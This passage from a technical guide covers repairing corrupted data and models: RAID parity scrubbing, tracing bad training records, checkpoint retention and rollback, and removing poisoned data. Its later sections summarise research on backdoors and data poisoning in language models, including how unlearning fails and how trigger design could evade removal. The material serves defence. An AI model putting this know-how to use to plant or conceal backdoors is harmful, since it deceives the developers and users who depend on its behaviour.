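| After the scrub | 1010 | 0111 | 0011 | 1110 |

Before the scrub, the correct D2 was still recoverable, since 1010 ⊕ 0011 ⊕ 1111 = 0110. But the scrub computes a parity of 1110 from the data and finds 1111 on the disk. It cannot determine which block is wrong, and it replaces the parity with 1110. A later rebuild of D2 then gives the corrupted value, 1010 ⊕ 0011 ⊕ 1110 = 0111.

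A block checksum would prevent this for ordinary bit damage, but not for a lost write.

Replacing the parity is still a reasonable default for single parity. According to the Linux RAID Wiki's *Scrubbing the drives*, the most likely cause of a mismatch is that the system saved new data but not the matching parity, for example during a crash. Debian's *md.4*, the manual page for Linux's RAID software, describes two kinds of scrub: "check" only records mismatches, while "repair" writes new parity or, on mirrored disks, overwrites the other copies with the contents of one. Running "check" first lets the operator compare the data with a manifest before repairing anything.

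Krioukov and colleagues estimated the effect of this hazard from yearly error rates for four data disks and one parity disk. When checksums were stored in parent blocks, where the modelled scrub couldn't test them, the chance of data loss was 0.486% with scrubbing and 0.153% without. But the model allowed only one disk error, so it left out the main benefit of scrubbing, which is finding a first error before a second one occurs. The result therefore supports giving the scrubber better checks rather than stopping scrubbing.

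One such check is a version number in each data block, with a second copy in the parity block. After a lost write, the data block has the lower number, so the scrubber can detect that the block is out of date. Combining version numbers with block checksums and two kinds of identity check reduced the modeled chance of data loss to zero.

### Finding the wrong block with double parity

RAID-6 stores a second parity block, Q, which multiplies each data block by a different number before combining them. For three data disks, the formulas in Anvin's *The mathematics of RAID-6* (2004) become:

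P = D1 ⊕ D2 ⊕ D3

Q = D1 ⊕ 2·D2 ⊕ 4·D3

RAID-6 uses a special arithmetic, but multiplying numbers this small by 2 just moves their bits one place to the left. The correct blocks give Q = 1010 ⊕ 1100 ⊕ 1100 = 1010. With the corrupted D2, the scrub computes 1010 ⊕ 1110 ⊕ 1100 = 1000.

P is now off by 1111 ⊕ 1110 = 0001, and Q is off by 1010 ⊕ 1000 = 0010. The second difference is twice the first, so the error is in D2, the block that Q multiplies by 2. An error in D1 would have made the differences equal, and one in D3 would have made the second four times the first. XORing the bad block with P's difference restores it to 0111 ⊕ 0001 = 0110. If only P or only Q disagrees with the data, that parity block is corrupt.

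The method assumes that only one block is wrong. Anvin warns that if two disks are corrupt in the same place, the repair can damage a third. Suppose D1 has become 1100 and D2 has become 0011. P is off by 0011 and Q by 1100, which is four times as much, so the calculation identifies D3 as the corrupt block, and the repair changes it from 0011 to 0000. All three data blocks are now wrong, yet both parities match. Good software stops when it finds a warning sign, such as a result that points to a disk that doesn't exist.

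RAID-6 software doesn't necessarily make this calculation. The Linux RAID Wiki warns that "repair" may rewrite both parities and leave the corruption in place, and recommends a separate program, raid6check.

### Tracing a bad record

By the time somebody finds a bad record in a corpus, other files and models may depend on it. The developers start from the earliest stored version in which the record is wrong and follow the lineage data forward to every cleaned shard, tokenised shard and training run that used it. They also need to look for less obvious descendants, such as synthetic text based on the record, a quality filter trained on it, and models that other people fine-tuned from an affected model.

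Deduplication complicates the deletion of damaged records. Suppose the raw data had 12 near-identical copies of a page and the deduplication program kept the one with the damaged text. Deleting that record would remove the page from the corpus, although 11 good copies remain in the raw data. It's better to rerun deduplication on that group.

The training order shows when a model read the record. If each step uses 4 million tokens and the record begins 240 billion tokens into the run, the model read it at about step 60,000. The record can't have affected earlier checkpoints unless another copy appeared earlier in the run.

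### Restore, refetch or drop

If a record no longer matches its hash, the developers can restore it from a copy that does. If the record was already wrong when it was hashed, the hash still matches and every backup has the same error. The developers then need a better source, such as the printed page behind a bad scan, or they can drop the record.

Downloading a web page again often fails to restore the original text. Many servers build pages afresh for each visitor, so the text can depend on the date and the visitor's country and browser. The owner may also have edited the page or sold the domain, and some sites send a cookie notice or an error message in place of the article. Idahl and colleagues recovered the exact original text for only 5% of the web pages they sampled. A new download therefore counts as a restored record only if it matches the old hash. Otherwise it's a new record, which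 needs its own identifier and date and has to pass through all the filters. An archive such as Common Crawl is a better place to look than the live site because it stores what its crawler received at the time.

When one record in a billion is corrupted, dropping it usually takes the least work. But removing tokens from a packed file shifts all the later ones, so a replay of the training run would use different batches. Developers who need to preserve the order can replace the record with the same number of padding tokens and exclude those from the loss.

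Whichever repair the dataset's maintainers choose, they should publish the result as a new version with its own manifest. They should also keep the old manifest, because it is still the reference for models trained on the old version.

### Rolling back a training run

A checkpoint that was corrupted on disk can be replaced with a good copy of the same file. If the training itself went wrong, every copy contains the same wrong weights, so the developers must return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the cause and repeat the training from there.

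Restarting from the newest checkpoint would repeat the least work, but that checkpoint is also the most likely to be corrupted. Each update starts from the previous weights, so an error at one step carries over into all later steps.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that chooses a checkpoint by test results instead of age. Between training steps, GPUs with the same role repeat a small part of the calculation on identical inputs, and SCOUT compares hashes of their results. If a strict majority agree, it flags any GPU with a different result as suspect.

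In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, these calculations always have the same shape, and SCOUT treats a checkpoint saved after a passed check as certified. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only some of its parts, so the shapes vary and a fault may appear at one shape but not another. For these models, SCOUT rotates through a list of *K* representative tests and gives checkpoints three states:

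| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Latest | The newest complete checkpoint, held in memory |
| Candidate | A checkpoint that SCOUT saved to durable storage after a full cycle of *K* passed tests |
| Verified | A former candidate, after a second full cycle of passed tests |

Each time a cycle ends without an error, SCOUT promotes the old candidate to verified and saves the latest checkpoint as the new candidate. A candidate needs a second clean cycle before promotion because a fault can begin partway through the first. Suppose only test 3 of 16 can expose a certain fault, and a GPU develops it just after passing test 3. The remaining 13 tests pass, so SCOUT saves a candidate that already contains errors. Test 3 fails in the next cycle, and SCOUT doesn't promote the candidate.

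The drawback is a longer rollback. With 16 tests run 20 steps apart, a cycle takes 320 steps, so the verified checkpoint can be up to 640 steps old.

SCOUT returns to the verified checkpoint after a confirmed computation error or when it can't reach one of the machines. If a GPU was only slow, SCOUT uses the latest checkpoint. After most other failures, it runs all *K* tests and uses the latest checkpoint only if they pass.

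Wang tested SCOUT on at most 16 GPUs, with faults injected by software, and it restored the correct state in the tested cases. Wang hasn't yet measured recovery time or the typical length of a rollback. A "verified" checkpoint can still contain an error that happened once and never recurred, because the tests only show whether the GPUs compute correctly when they are run. The tests would also miss bad training data, since healthy GPUs all compute the same result from it.

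### How many checkpoints to keep

Rollback works only if a clean checkpoint still exists. Suppose a training program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and keeps the last five. A faulty GPU corrupts the weights at step 10,200, and the developers notice at step 16,500. The five checkpoints they have, from steps 12,000 to 16,000, are all corrupted. The program deleted the last clean one, from step 10,000, when it saved step 15,000.

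Deterministic replay may not reveal the problem at this point. If the GPU made only one error, healthy machines that start from the step 12,000 checkpoint will reproduce the stored step 13,000 checkpoint exactly, because both checkpoints contain the same damage. Only a replay from step 10,000 to step 11,000 would show a mismatch, and the step 10,000 checkpoint no longer exists.

Let *s* be the number of steps between checkpoints and *L* the longest delay between an error and its discovery. During that delay the program can save at most ⌊*L*/*s*⌋ + 1 tainted checkpoints, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It needs room for one clean checkpoint as well, so the number to keep is

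*n* ≥ ⌊*L*/*s*⌋ + 2

Here *L* is 6,300 steps, so *n* = 8. Seven checkpoints would have been enough in this case, but not if the error had entered at step 10,900 with the same delay. For a trillion-parameter model with 14 TB checkpoints, keeping eight instead of five takes another 42 TB of storage.

Nobody knows *L* in advance, and most of the GPU incidents that AEGIS detected caused no visible failure. A safer rule is to keep the newest verified checkpoint until a newer one has been verified. Developers should also keep some checkpoints until the run ends, say one every 10,000 steps. In the example, they would then have had to repeat 6,500 steps instead of all 16,500.

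Bad data can go unnoticed much longer than a bad GPU, often until after the model's release. Developers should therefore keep the checkpoints they save occasionally even after training ends.

### When the model has already learned the bad data

Training on a bad document can change weights throughout a model, and every later update builds on those changes. Nobody can pick out the affected weights and restore only them. Storage does not have this problem because a bad block sits at a known address.

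Retraining without the bad documents removes their influence completely, and a rollback can shorten the work. If the only bad document appeared at step 60,000 of 100,000, the developers can resume from just before that step and repeat the last 40% of the run. A rollback helps much less when poisoned documents are scattered through the run. With 250 at random positions, the first appears after 0.4% of the run on average, so the developers have to repeat nearly everything.

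Retraining also fails if some of the poisoned examples remain. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that the undiscovered examples put the trigger back into the new model. If developers found and removed half of 500 poisoned documents, the remaining 250 would still have been enough to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Two cheaper options start from the damaged model. Developers can continue training it on clean data, or they can try *machine unlearning*, a group of methods that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. (Researchers often count continued training as one of these methods.)

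Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared eight methods under generous conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were a small image classifier and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. In one test, 1,250 of 50,000 training images carried poison meant to make the classifier worse in general:

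| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continued training on clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy of the model | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned examples | 10.0% |

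Continued training recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy, but the last three methods left the classifier worse than before. With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing.

Continued training did much worse against targeted poison, which makes a model give a chosen wrong answer in particular cases. The model typically kept its high overall accuracy, but the attack still worked. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

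Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. Suppose a model has two weights whose correct values are 1 and 0, and poison has changed them to 0.8 and 0.5. If the clean data provides a gradient only for the first weight, further training restores it to 1 and leaves the second at 0.5. The evidence comes from simple linear and logistic models, so the explanations may not fully account for what happens in a language model.

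The study also shows that a common test of unlearning could easily mislead a developer. The test checks whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the removed examples, and most of the methods did well on it. The researchers then used examples to which they had added random noise, and found that the model's gradients still correlated with that noise, so traces of the supposedly forgotten examples remained.

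*MUBox* (2025) again found that the success of unlearning varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy.

Two papers offer more hope of removing backdoors whose triggers defenders don't know. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that planting new backdoors in a language model and then removing them also removes the existing ones. One version of the method kept the model useful, but another, based on gradient ascent, degraded it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others. It warns that attackers could use this finding to design triggers that affect the model's activations differently from the ones defenders usually remove.

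These methods could be valuable because they don't require a list of the poisoned documents. But suppressing a behaviour achieves less than removing the influence of the data. A developer who needs the model to stop responding to a trigger might accept suppression after thorough testing, but one who must show that the weights came only from approved data has to retrain.

### Choosing a repair

| Finding | Action |
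|---|---|
| A shard or checkpoint fails its hash, and another copy passes | Copy the good file, verify the new copy, then replace the damaged one |
| Copies or parity disagree, and no trusted hash exists | Change nothing yet; use double parity or a third copy, or rebuild from an earlier stage |
| An intact file has the wrong name or label | Correct the label and trace every run that used the file |
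| A bad record that no model has read | Restore, correct or drop it, then rebuild the shards derived from it |
| The only source for a lost record is the web | Accept a download that matches the old hash; treat anything else as a new record |
| A GPU made errors during training | Remove the GPU and resume from the last checkpoint that predates the errors |
| A model read a few known bad records late in training | Resume from before the first of them, without those records |
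| A model read many bad records, all of them known | Retrain if the use justifies the cost; otherwise continue on clean data and test for the specific harm |
| A model has a backdoor, and its source is unknown | Try to suppress it, keep the model away from sensitive uses and continue the search before retraining |
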